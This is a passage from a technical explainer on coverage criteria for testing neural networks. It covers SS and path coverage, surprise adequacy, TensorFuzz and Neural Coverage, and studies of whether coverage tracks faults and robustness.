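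Sun and colleagues therefore compute the missing tests. Once each ReLU neuron is fixed as on or off, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition. Each requirement on a sign then becomes a linear inequality, and linear programming can find an input that satisfies all of them.

Suppose the tester starts from the input (0.1, 0) in the toy network and wants to cover the pair made up of the first neuron in each hidden layer. The new input (a, b) must satisfy four inequalities:

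- 4a + b < 0, so that the first neuron changes sign
- −2b ≥ 0, so that the second neuron stays positive
- b − a < 0, so that the third neuron stays negative
- 14b < 0, so that the first neuron in the next layer changes sign

The last inequality is short because only the second neuron is still active, and it contributes −7 × (−2b). The solver looks for the solution closest to the starting input, measured by the larger of the changes to the two numbers. Both numbers have to change by slightly more than 0.08, and (0.01, −0.09) satisfies all four inequalities. The input (0, −1) in the table above also covers this pair, but it changes one number by 1.

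Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a tool called DeepConcolic. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic", because the tool alternates between running the network on actual inputs and solving inequalities for unknown ones. It works through a list of targets, which can come from SS coverage, NC or NBC:

1. Start with a single input and cross off every target that it meets.
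2. Run the existing tests to find which of them comes closest to meeting one of the remaining targets. For SS coverage, this means looking for the neuron whose total is nearest to zero, after adjusting for the typical size of activations in each layer.
3. Solve for a new input that meets the target.
4. If the new input is valid, add it to the suite. If not, repeat steps 2 and 3, and set the target aside once the search has used up its computing budget.
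5. Continue until the suite has met every target or the tool has given up on those that remain.

A separate oracle then checks whether any new input gets a different label from a nearly identical one. DeepConcolic rejects a new input if it is too far from a known one (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, 2021). Testers can also add filters for data such as smartphone motion readings, where a small change can still produce an impossible record. These checks make SS tests more realistic than most tests designed to increase SNAC, but they leave some targets unmet.

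If the solver finds no solution, the target may still be achievable. The inequalities assume that the layers before the pair keep the starting input's on/off pattern, and another starting input might have a pattern that works. Checking whether a given suite meets a target is quick, but Sun, Wu and colleagues show that deciding whether any suite could meet it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Testers therefore can't simply remove the impossible targets and score the suite on the rest.

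Some targets are impossible even in the toy network. If its two inputs are pixel brightnesses, 4a + b can't be negative, so the first neuron never changes sign and three of the nine pairs can't be covered. Under NC, this neuron would be covered after one test.

Sun and colleagues used linear programming to reach between 86.7% and 100% SS coverage on ten small digit-recognition networks. Pairs in deeper layers tended to be harder to cover. On the network with the lowest coverage, it is unclear how many of the uncovered pairs were impossible to cover and how many the search missed. For larger networks, the researchers replaced the solver with a gradient search, which is faster but can miss a solution that exists.

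### How quickly the targets multiply

Two hidden layers of 200 neurons each contain 400 neurons, but the number of targets depends on what a criterion counts.

| What the criterion counts | Targets |
|---|---|
| Neurons (NC, SNAC, TKNC) | 400 |
| Out-of-range regions (NBC) | 800 |
| Neuron pairs across the two layers (SS) | 40,000 |
| On/off states of two neurons in one layer | 159,200 |
| Activation ranges (KMNC, k = 1,000) | 400,000 |
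| On/off patterns of the whole network | 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰ |

For SS coverage, the number of neuron pairs is the sum of the products of adjacent layer sizes. Making every layer ten times wider gives ten times as many neurons but a hundred times as many pairs.

KMNC has more targets than SS coverage here, but they are much easier to cover because every test can reach up to 400 of them. Two tests that flip a single neuron in the first layer cover at most 200 pairs, and testers usually have to construct them. On networks of similar size, each run of Sun and colleagues' solver took half a second to a second, so one run for each of the 40,000 pairs would take about 6 to 11 hours. Measuring SS coverage is also slow, because any two tests might together cover a neuron pair, and 10,000 tests form nearly 50 million combinations. The computing time becomes a serious obstacle on large language models.

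To reduce the work, Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the connections that matter most, taken as the ten largest weights into each neuron. This would cut the 40,000 pairs to 2,000. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples were similar to those for the full set.

DeepCT, also in Guo and colleagues' survey, looks at combinations of neurons within a layer. For each pair, the tests should produce all four on/off combinations. This requires an input on which the nose and red neurons are both active, so it leads more directly to the clown than SS coverage does. A fault that depends on three neurons may still go undetected, and covering every group of three in the two layers would create 21 million targets. Many combinations may also be impossible to produce. If one neuron responds to wheels and another to anything round, no input may activate the first without the second.

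### Paths and causes

In DeepPath (2019), path coverage is based on paths made up of one neuron from each of several consecutive layers. Each combination of on/off states for the neurons on a path is a separate target. Three layers of 200 neurons each give 8 million paths and 64 million targets, and each additional layer of that size multiplies the number of targets by 400. Because of this growth, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) excluded path coverage from their experiments on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*.

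Most of those paths probably have little to do with the network's answer. *NPC* (2022), short for neuron path coverage, keeps only the paths that contribute most to it. It traces an output backwards through the network to find the neurons that contributed most, and links them into "critical decision paths". One version of the criterion checks which of these paths the tests follow, and the other checks how much of the range of activations along each path they exercise. This makes the targets fewer and more meaningful, but the score now depends on how well the tracing identifies the neurons that contributed most. The criterion also needs class labels, so it doesn't apply directly to networks that output a number, such as a steering angle.

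Ji and colleagues proposed causality-aware coverage in 2023. It addresses the weakness in the SS example, where a different neuron caused the flip. According to Ren and colleagues, it tests a connection from neuron x to neuron y by scaling down the other neurons that feed into y, with the largest reductions for those whose activations vary most closely with x. It then recalculates y and tests statistically whether y still depends on x. If so, the suite has recovered that connection, and the score is the share of all connections recovered.

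This is closer to what "independently affects" means in MC/DC, and it doesn't require a special pair of inputs for each connection. But a connection with a weight near zero may have too little effect for any test suite to detect. The statistical test also uses all the inputs together, so adding inputs could make a recovered connection disappear and lower the score.

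## Distance and spread: surprise coverage and Neural Coverage

A criterion can treat a whole layer's activations as one point in space, with one coordinate per neuron, instead of listing combinations of neurons. For the nose and red neurons in the network that sorts cars from faces, an ordinary face is the point (1, 0), a red car is (0, 1) and the clown is (1, 1). Once the face and the car have activated both neurons, the clown adds nothing to neuron coverage, but its point is some distance from the other two. A layer of 200 neurons works the same way in 200 dimensions. Researchers have built criteria that measure how far a test's point is from the training data, how far it is from earlier tests, and how widely the points of all the tests spread out.

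### Three measures of surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that counting criteria reveal little about individual inputs. On KMNC with k sections, for example, any single input whose activations stay within the training range scores 1/k, regardless of its content. They proposed measuring an input's surprise, which is how far its activations lie from those seen on the training data. For a classifier, they compare the input only with training inputs that the network gives the same label. If the network labels a clown as a car, the clown is compared with training inputs that the network also labels as cars.

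Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) estimates how densely the training points fill the space around the new one. It places a bell-shaped bump on each training point and averages the bumps:

f̂(x) = (1/|T|) Σ K(a(x) − a(t))

LSA(x) = −log f̂(x)

Here a(x) is the layer's activations on input x, the sum runs over the training inputs t in the comparison set T, and K is the bump. Suppose all the training cars are at (0, 1). With bumps of width 0.5, another car at that point has a surprise of 0.5 and the clown has 2.5. With width 0.1, the values are −2.8 and 47.2. The clown is more surprising at both widths, but the values have no natural scale and can be negative.

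Distance-based surprise (DSA) is a ratio of two distances:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(t₁)‖ / ‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖

where t₁ is the nearest training input with the same label as x, and t₂ is the training input with a different label that is nearest to t₁. The clown is 1 away from the nearest car, which is 1.41 away from the nearest face, so its DSA is 0.71. A car at (0.1, 1) scores 0.07. This version only works for classifiers, because a network that outputs a steering angle has no classes to compare.

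Both versions compare each new input with a large number of training inputs. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, therefore introduced a cheaper version based on the Mahalanobis distance (MDSA), which summarises the training points in advance:

MDSA(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ))

The vector μ holds the average activations. The covariance matrix S holds how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. If the neurons are uncorrelated, MDSA measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose the training cars average 0.1 on the nose neuron and 1 on the red neuron, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. The clown is nine standard deviations above average on the nose neuron, so its MDSA is 9. An unusually bright car at (0.1, 2) is slightly further from the average in ordinary distance, but its MDSA is 2.

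In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) recommend MDSA for general use because it is the fastest to compute. Their printed formula uses S instead of S⁻¹, which would make the bright car more surprising than the clown (0.5 against 0.09). The 2020 paper has the correct formula.

The three measures can rank the same inputs differently. Kim, Feldt and Yoo ranked inputs by each measure and compared the rankings by correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between LSA and MDSA ranged from 0.67 to 0.94 on six networks. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, DSA had a correlation of only 0.10 with LSA and 0.23 with MDSA.

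### From surprise to surprise coverage

To get a coverage score, Kim and colleagues divide the range of surprise values between a lower bound L and an upper bound U into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that at least one test falls into:

SC(X) = (number of buckets containing the surprise of at least one test in X) / n

If the DSA range from 0 to 2 is divided into four equal buckets, the car at 0.07 falls into the first and the clown at 0.71 into the second, so surprise coverage is 50%. A test suite needs both familiar and surprising inputs to reach high coverage.

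The bounds are necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. A traffic sign might be very surprising to a network that classifies animals, but it would be a pointless test. The researchers chose the bounds by hand for each network. In 2018, Kim and colleagues set the upper bound for LSA at 2,000 for a digit network and 5 for Chauffeur, a self-driving network. For the same layer of Chauffeur, the 2023 paper used a range of −70 to 0, which doesn't overlap with the earlier range of 0 to 5. Chauffeur's ordinary test images still scored almost the same in both papers, 48.9% and 47.2%.

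Once the bounds and the number of buckets are fixed, surprise coverage has the three properties expected of a criterion: adding tests never lowers it, the order of the tests doesn't affect it, and its maximum is 100%. Each test falls into at most one bucket, so covering a thousand buckets takes at least a thousand tests.

Surprise coverage records how far a test is from the training data but not in which direction. Once the clown picture has filled the bucket from 0.5 to 1, any other picture with a surprise in that range adds no coverage, even if it is strange for a different reason. An empty bucket, such as the one from 1 to 1.5, is also hard to act on because its range doesn't indicate what a suitable input might look like.

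### What surprise is good for

Surprise is more clearly connected to errors when testers use it to rank inputs. Kim and colleagues found that networks were less accurate on more surprising test images across several image collections. They also tested how well surprise separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example is more surprising than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

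The result can depend heavily on the layer. In the 2018 digit network, LSA had an AUC of 99.5% for Carlini–Wagner examples at the first activation layer. At the last hidden layer the AUC was 38.0%, meaning the adversarial examples were usually less surprising than ordinary digits. In the 2023 experiments, the deepest layer gave the best result in 17 of 57 cases, so testers can't simply always pick it or always avoid it.

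Retraining the network also changes the result. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit network 100 times from different random starting points. LSA's AUC for adversarial examples ranged from 88% to 96%. For more realistic changes, such as lower contrast, LSA averaged 78% and DSA 84%. They also made DSA much faster, cutting the time to score 10,000 digits on a laptop from almost five minutes to 13 seconds. Using only a third of the training data barely affected detection.

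Kim and colleagues reported in 2018 that choosing retraining data by surprise could improve accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5% in relative terms, from 15.6% to 27.7%. They retrained the network on 100 adversarial examples drawn at random from the lowest quarter, lower half, lower three quarters or whole of the surprise range. The whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons, but drawing at random from the whole range is almost the same as ignoring surprise. The experiment suggests that training only on unsurprising examples is a mistake, but it doesn't show that selecting by surprise works better than chance.

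The 2020 study with Hyundai is a more convincing application. The company's network labels every pixel in a road scene, and people have to label images by hand to check it. Labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600 at commercial rates. Because the network performed better on unsurprising images, Kim and colleagues could skip labelling many of them. They estimated savings of up to 50% with negligible error in the measured performance. This approach only requires surprise to rank images reasonably well, and engineers don't have to decide what counts as full coverage.

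### TensorFuzz: distance from earlier tests

A test can also be new compared with earlier tests instead of the training data. In *TensorFuzz*, Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow store the activations of each input they keep. They count a new input as new coverage if its nearest stored point is more than a distance L away:

min ‖a(x) − a(s)‖ > L, over all stored inputs s

Almost any change to an image slightly alters the activations, so requiring only that they differ from all stored ones would be useless for guiding a search. Odena and Goodfellow wanted a check that is fast, works on many kinds of network, is hard to exhaust, and rewards gradual progress. They often got good results from storing only the last layer's outputs or the activations just before them, and they used an approximate search to find the nearest stored activations quickly.

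The clown comes after the ordinary face and the red car and is 1 away from both, so it counts as new with L = 0.5 but not with L = 1.2. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) used thresholds of 10 to 50 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, these had to be multiplied by 100 because otherwise any input would have counted as new.

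As Guo and colleagues describe it, TensorFuzz measures coverage as the number of separate clusters of activations. This number can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose a layer has one neuron, the distance threshold L is 10, and three tests produce activations of 0, 6 and 12. In that order, the tool keeps 0, rejects 6 because it is too close to 0, and keeps 12, so it counts two clusters. If 6 comes first, 0 and 12 are both too close to it, and the tool counts one. This order dependence matters little for a fuzzer, which only has to decide whether to keep the latest input, but it is a problem for comparing finished test suites.

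### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues argue that the layer, not the neuron, is the basic unit of computation in a network, because neurons in a layer process features jointly. They list eight requirements for a coverage criterion. It should:

1. describe the continuous output of each neuron precisely
2. take correlations between neurons into account
3. analyse how a layer's outputs are distributed
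4. respond to how densely the outputs fill different regions
5. be able to use information from the training data
6. run as matrix operations, which graphics processors handle efficiently
7. be cheap to update when new tests arrive
8. have no settings for the user to choose

Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's activations spread out. For neurons i and j, it first calculates the covariance, which is an average over all the tests:

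cov(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ) × (aⱼ − mean of aⱼ)

The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer l with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the covariances and divides by m², and the total score is the sum over all layers:

NLC(l) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

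NLC = Σ NLC(l)

For the ordinary face and the red car, both neurons have a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25. The absolute values of the four entries in the covariance matrix add up to 1, and dividing by 4 gives this layer a score of 0.25.

To evaluate NLC, Yuan and colleagues constructed test suites that they believed had an obvious order. For example, they took 100 test images and added random noise to make either 10,000 or 100,000 altered copies. They reasoned that the original 10,000 test images were more diverse than either set of copies, and that the larger set of copies was more diverse than the smaller one. These are some of the results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, counting only coverage beyond what the training data had already reached:

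| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSA buckets, width 1 | 196 | 628 | 423 |
| LSA buckets, width 10 | 44 | 69 | 83 |
| TensorFuzz clusters, L = 10 | 55 | 60 | 44 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

NLC produced the expected order here, on the other image classifiers, and on a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Most other criteria gave the largest set the highest score. Surprise coverage usually scored even 10,000 noisy copies above the real test images, which suggests that it responds more to unfamiliar noise than to variety in what the images show.

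NLC also gave higher scores to adversarial examples than to ordinary test images. On ResNet50, the score was 1.0 for the test images, 2.4 for examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack and 22.9 for examples from the PGD attack. When NLC guided a fuzzer on CIFAR-10, 8,716 of the 10,000 output images were misclassified, compared with 4,730 for random changes and fewer than 750 for each of the surprise criteria. Calculating NLC for 10,000 images took 4.4 seconds, nearly twice as long as neuron coverage but only about a hundredth as long as DSA.

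### How new tests can lower the score

In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues dispute both the design of NLC and this evaluation. Two of the five reviewers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise adequacy, one of the methods that NLC outperformed. However, most of the review's objections are mathematical, so readers can check them independently.

NLC uses variance, so it can fall when a suite grows. In the earlier example, adding tests at +5 and −5 to tests at +10 and −10 lowered the variance from 100 to 62.5. The same happens when the clown picture, the only test that exposes the fault, is added to the ordinary face and the red car. Both variances fall to 0.22 and the covariance becomes −0.11, so the layer's score drops from 0.25 to 0.17.

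Yuan and colleagues knew that variance could fall as tests are added, so they update the score only when the variance rises. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and it stays there because adding +5 and −5 would lower the variance. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

To see how much this matters, Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test sets 20 times and recalculated NLC for three networks. Depending on the network, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Differences of this size would not change the order in the table above, where the test images score more than twice as high as the noisy copies. But they could easily reverse a comparison between two similar suites, or make a small addition look helpful when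 it wasn't.

NLC also has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues chose not to set one and advise developers to push the score as high as they can. They suggest that a score that has stopped rising indicates nearly complete exploration. But with their repair, the score also stays flat if a new test would lower the variances and covariances, as the clown does, so a plateau could also mean that the remaining failures don't increase the spread.

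The review adds that no other criterion it examined fails in the same way as NLC. But TensorFuzz's cluster count has at least the problem of depending on input order, as the example with 0, 6 and 12 shows.

### What the sum leaves out

A covariance matrix contains a lot of information about the shape of a cloud of points, and NLC reduces it to one number. Kim and colleagues give two matrices for a layer of three neurons:

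```
4  1  0        4  0  2
1  4  1        0  4  0
0  1  4        2  0  4
```

In the first layer, the middle neuron is correlated with both of the others, which are not correlated with each other. In the second, the two outer neurons are correlated and the middle one is independent. The entries add up to 16 in both cases, so the layers get the same score. The sum also counts each covariance twice, because it appears on both sides of the diagonal, but each variance only once.

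Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the matrix instead, which is the product of its eigenvalues and reflects the volume the points spread over. The two matrices above have determinants of 56 and 48, so they can be told apart this way. The determinant also works better for the clown. The ordinary face and the red car lie on a line, which has no area, so their determinant is 0. Adding the clown forms a triangle and raises the determinant to 0.04.

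The reviewers acknowledge that the determinant takes longer to compute and doesn't solve NLC's basic problems. For a layer with one neuron, the determinant is the variance, so it still drops from 100 to 62.5. The determinant would also be zero for any layer with a neuron that never activates, however varied the other activations were. The first hidden layer of the toy network with pixel brightnesses as inputs has such a neuron, so every test suite would score zero there. A large layer would score zero until the suite had more tests than the layer has neurons.

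Summing the layers' scores causes a separate problem, because one layer can dominate the total. In every network Kim and colleagues measured, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total score. Some of this may reflect the scale of the activations. Rescaling the weights can make a hidden layer's activations ten times larger without changing the network's outputs, but it makes that layer's NLC a hundred times larger.

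Deeper layers tend to represent more abstract features, which could justify the emphasis on the last layer, but the reviewers reply that Yuan and colleagues intended to include every layer. The reviewers recommend reporting a separate score for each layer, as code coverage tools do for each file. But one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, leaving no overall winner.

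### Was the expected order right?

Yuan and colleagues judged each criterion by whether it ranked the test suites in the expected order, so their conclusions depend on that order being correct. The review argues that the expected order is often wrong, because a network may respond very differently to two images that look alike to a person.

To test this, Kim and colleagues compared histograms of neuron activations on CIFAR-10. They divided the test images into 100 clusters, chose one image from each and made noisy copies of them. The copies had almost the same average histogram as the full test set, with a divergence of 0.00008, where 0 means identical. Copies of 100 random images came similarly close, at 0.00006, but copies of 100 images from a single cluster had a divergence of 0.0114. Noisy copies can therefore preserve the overall distribution of activations, but they may still be less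 useful than 10,000 different photographs, since a rare but important image would hardly affect an average histogram.

The reviewers' second objection is that a suite with more failures shouldn't necessarily get a higher coverage score. Yuan and colleagues had treated the higher scores of adversarial examples as evidence in NLC's favour. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers much less code than a large suite whose tests all pass. A suite of adversarial examples may likewise reveal many failures while leaving most normal behaviour untested.

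They had also altered 1,000 test images in the style of an adversarial attack without changing the network's answers. They argued that this set should score lower than the 10,000 original images, because it was smaller and caused no new errors. NLC gave it a lower score in every case, while NBC and SNAC never did. Kim and colleagues respond that such images are close to the point where the network changes its answer, so they might reveal faults in later versions of it. They checked this with 101 mutants, copies of a network with deliberately introduced faults. The original test images detected 44 mutants and the altered images detected 46.

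That is weak evidence against the expected order. The difference is only two mutants, and the reviewers don't say that they reduced the altered test set to 1,000 images, so they may not have tested the size difference that Yuan and colleagues relied on. But the result shows that images can be useful for testing even if the network classifies them correctly. The reviewers propose comparing criteria on their ability to detect real or deliberately introduced faults, and on series of suites in which each contains the previous one, so that at least the order is certain.

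### Countable goals or a continuous score

The dispute over NLC shows that the first and last of Yuan and colleagues' requirements conflict with the usual purpose of a coverage criterion. If a criterion divides activations into ranges, buckets or clusters, testers get a list of goals and can tell how many they have met. But someone has to choose the divisions, because networks have no natural ones like the difference between a line of code running and not running. Nothing special happens when an activation rises from 0.49 to 0.51, for example.

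The choice of bucket width can determine which suite looks better. In the table above, the larger set of noisy copies fills more LSA buckets than the smaller set when the buckets have width 1, but fewer when they have width 10, even though the activations are unchanged.

A continuous score such as NLC doesn't require these choices, but it also doesn't give testers a list of goals to cover. If a suite scores 1.03, they can't tell what it has missed or whether that score is high enough.

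Some continuous scores avoid NLC's other two problems. Kim and colleagues mention possible measures based on volume. One example would be the volume of the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the test points. For a single neuron, this is the distance between the lowest and highest activations. It is 20 for the tests at +10 and −10, stays at 20 after adding +5 and −5, and doesn't depend on their order. But it has no natural maximum, and tests between the extremes don't increase it. The volume within a certain distance of any test would increase when new tests fill the gaps, but someone has to choose the distance. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, either volume would also be very hard to compute.

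The conflict is more serious for some uses of the score than for others. The 2026 review accepts that NLC can help a tool search for new tests, since a search only needs a way to compare inputs. But deciding when to stop testing requires a list of goals or a known maximum, and for a layer's activations, both depend on boundaries that someone has chosen.

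## What counts as a fault, and how well coverage tracks it

Kim and colleagues want researchers to judge coverage criteria by how well they detect faults. That requires counting faults, which is hard in a neural network because there is no faulty line of code to find. Researchers have counted several things instead, and their choice affects whether coverage seems to work.

### Failures and faults in a network

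Many studies count adversarial examples, and others count ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong. Both count failures rather than the faults that cause them. Suppose one set of test images contains 50 handwritten 4s that a network mistakes for 9s because their tops are closed, and another contains five failures, each with a different cause. The set of 4s has ten times as many failures but reveals one problem instead of five.

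Researchers can estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures and counting the groups. They can also plant a defect, such as the mislabelled 9s that Pei and colleagues put into their training data, and check whether the tests reveal it. They then know how many defects there are to find, but planted defects may not resemble the ones that arise by accident.

### The effect of test suite size

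Researchers who study ordinary programs often make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small artificial bug, and count how many of these bugs a test suite detects. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, compared this count with code coverage. The correlation was moderate to high overall, but usually only low to moderate among suites with the same number of tests. Stricter forms of coverage were no more informative.

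The correlation drops because adding tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of faults found. Six invented suites show how this works:

| Suite | Tests | Coverage | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% | 3 |
| B | 10 | 45% | 2 |
| C | 10 | 50% | 3 |
| D | 100 | 80% | 9 |
| E | 100 | 85% | 8 |
| F | 100 | 90% | 9 |

A rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Across all six suites, the rank correlation between coverage and faults is 0.79, but it is 0 among the three small suites and 0 among the three large ones. In this example, coverage only distinguishes suites of 10 tests from suites of 100, and the tester already knows each suite's size.

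Whether to hold suite size fixed depends on what the tester wants to find out. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that developers usually have just one suite to assess and seldom compare several. It studied suites from many open-source projects and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite detects. For a developer with one suite, high coverage is a good sign even if it mostly reflects the number of tests. But someone who has a million unlabelled images and can label only 1,000 must choose which 1,000, and a criterion that mainly tracks size doesn't help with that choice.

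Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose assessing how well a criterion's goals represent a given fault. In the door lock program, the MC/DC goal for the card number represents the fault perfectly, while the statement coverage goal of running line 4 does not. For neuron coverage to help in the same way, a test that activates a new neuron would have to be more likely to fail than one that doesn't.

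### Adversarial examples

In the DeepGauge experiments, coverage may have risen after the researchers added adversarial examples simply because the test set was larger. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of adding adversarial and ordinary inputs, using ResNet-20, an image classifier, and photographs from CIFAR-10. The first 5,000 photographs gave a KMNC of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

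They then ran a much larger experiment with test sets of equal size. Their nine networks classified images, recognised spoken words or steered cars. They compared seven criteria: neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, TKNC, surprise coverage using LSA, and surprise coverage using DSA. For each network and each method of altering inputs, they made 500 test sets that mixed ordinary and altered inputs in random proportions. If a criterion tracks adversarial examples, the sets with more of them should score higher.

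The coverage criteria mostly did not track faults. With 1,000 inputs per set, the rank correlation for KMNC reached 0.4 in only one of 29 combinations of network and method, and it was significantly negative in 13. SNAC did best among the structural criteria, reaching 0.4 in five combinations. Smaller test sets gave similar results.

Li and colleagues (2019) had already offered a reason in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Structural criteria divide the possible activations into many small regions. Adversarial examples occur throughout these regions, while ordinary inputs are sparse, so reaching a new region doesn't make a test more likely to find a failure. They concluded that earlier successes probably came from searches aimed at adversarial examples rather than from high coverage. DeepXplore's results fit this, since it found more disagreements with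 its coverage term switched off.

Adversarial examples are also very common. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, report a 91% success rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack on small digit networks. If each adversarial example counts as a fault, nearly every ordinary digit has a fault close by, so testers don't need coverage to guide the search.

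SNAC's results depended heavily on the attack. On ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 for examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) but only 0.14 for Carlini–Wagner examples. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner attack, FGSM doesn't minimize the change to the input, so its examples tend to be further from ordinary images and more likely to push neurons above their training maximum. Here SNAC seems to measure how unusual the inputs are, and only indirectly whether the network gets them wrong.

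Surprise coverage with LSA did much better, with correlations of at least 0.4 on five of the nine networks. For Carlini–Wagner examples, the correlation was 0.91 on the digit network LeNet-5 and 0.68 on ResNet-20. But these results depended on the upper bound of the surprise range, which the researchers first set to the highest surprise value of any test input. When they lowered the bound to exclude the most surprising tenth, these two correlations fell to −0.21 and −0.86, probably because many adversarial examples now lay above the bound and no longer filled any bucket, so sets with more of them scored lower.

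The buckets can cause problems even with the higher bound. On VGG-16, another image classifier, Chen and colleagues found that many adversarial examples were more surprising than ordinary images, but their surprise values were so similar that they filled very few buckets. The coverage score therefore lost most of the information that separated the two groups.

### Coverage and robustness

Some researchers have looked for a link between coverage and a network's robustness, meaning how well its answers withstand small changes to the input. Dong and colleagues trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time. This gave them 100 networks. They measured eight coverage criteria on the standard test images. One of their robustness measures was the CLEVER score, which estimates how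 far an input can change before an adversarial example becomes possible.

They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the networks two at a time:

τ = share of pairs where both measures agree on the order − share where they disagree

The τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. Ignoring ties, the network with higher neuron coverage was also the more robust one in about 36 to 42% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The only significant positive correlation between any criterion and robustness was a weak one for SNAC on the CIFAR-10 networks.

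This is weak evidence about fault-finding, however, because every network trained on the same data faced the same test images. The comparison shows which networks have more active neurons on those images, but not whether a higher-coverage test suite would find more faults in a particular network than a lower-coverage one.

Dong and colleagues also measured how much coverage rose when they added adversarial examples to the test set, and how much more robust each network became after retraining with such examples. No criterion showed a positive correlation between the two, and TKNC showed a negative one on CIFAR-10. The researchers point out that fixing a bug in a program reliably improves it, but a retrained network may differ considerably from the original. A test can therefore reveal a real problem even if retraining on it helps little.

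Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared tests generated to raise coverage with tests from ordinary gradient-based attacks. The attacks found more defects and were more useful for making the networks robust. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended this work and again found more failures with gradient-based methods. These results depend on how good each search method is as well as on the criterion, so they don't show whether coverage is a good way to score existing tests.

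### Ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong

Chen and colleagues also made test sets that contained only ordinary inputs, and compared coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. These are some of the rank correlations for sets of 1,000 inputs:

| Network | Test sets | NC | KMNC | SNAC | Surprise coverage (LSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits) | with Carlini–Wagner examples | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
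| LeNet-5 (digits) | ordinary only | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Dave (driving) | with changed lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
| Dave (driving) | ordinary only | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| DeepSpeech (speech) | with altered audio | −0.77 | −0.49 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| DeepSpeech (speech) | ordinary only | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Surprise coverage seems to track failures very well when inputs are altered, while neuron coverage sometimes seems misleading. The two differ very little on ordinary inputs, for which 45 of the 61 correlations across all the networks and criteria were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. The highest was 0.20.

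Chen and colleagues attribute the weak correlation between coverage and ordinary errors to the small number of errors. LeNet-5 gets 1.3% of digits wrong, so a set of 1,000 contains about 13 failures, and that number varies little between sets. This can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-19 gets 35% of its photographs wrong and its highest correlation was still only 0.19.

A more general problem is that randomly sampled sets differ little in how many errors they contain. VGG-19 makes about 353 errors on a set of 1,000 random photographs, and roughly two thirds of such sets will be within 15 of that number. By contrast, the mixed sets range from almost no adversarial examples to almost entirely adversarial examples. The experiment with ordinary inputs therefore shows only that coverage doesn't reflect small, chance differences in the number of errors. The number might differ more in a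 set selected for high coverage.

### Clusters of similar failures

Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who wrote *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, argue that counting wrong answers is misleading because so many of them have the same cause. They estimated the number of faults in each network as follows:

1. Run the network on all its training and test images and collect the failures.
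2. Describe each failing image by 512 features from VGG-16, which here is a separate network trained on a large photo collection. Add the image's true class and the wrong label that the tested network gave it.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions.
4. Search for dense clusters, count each one as a fault, and discard any failures that don't belong to a cluster.

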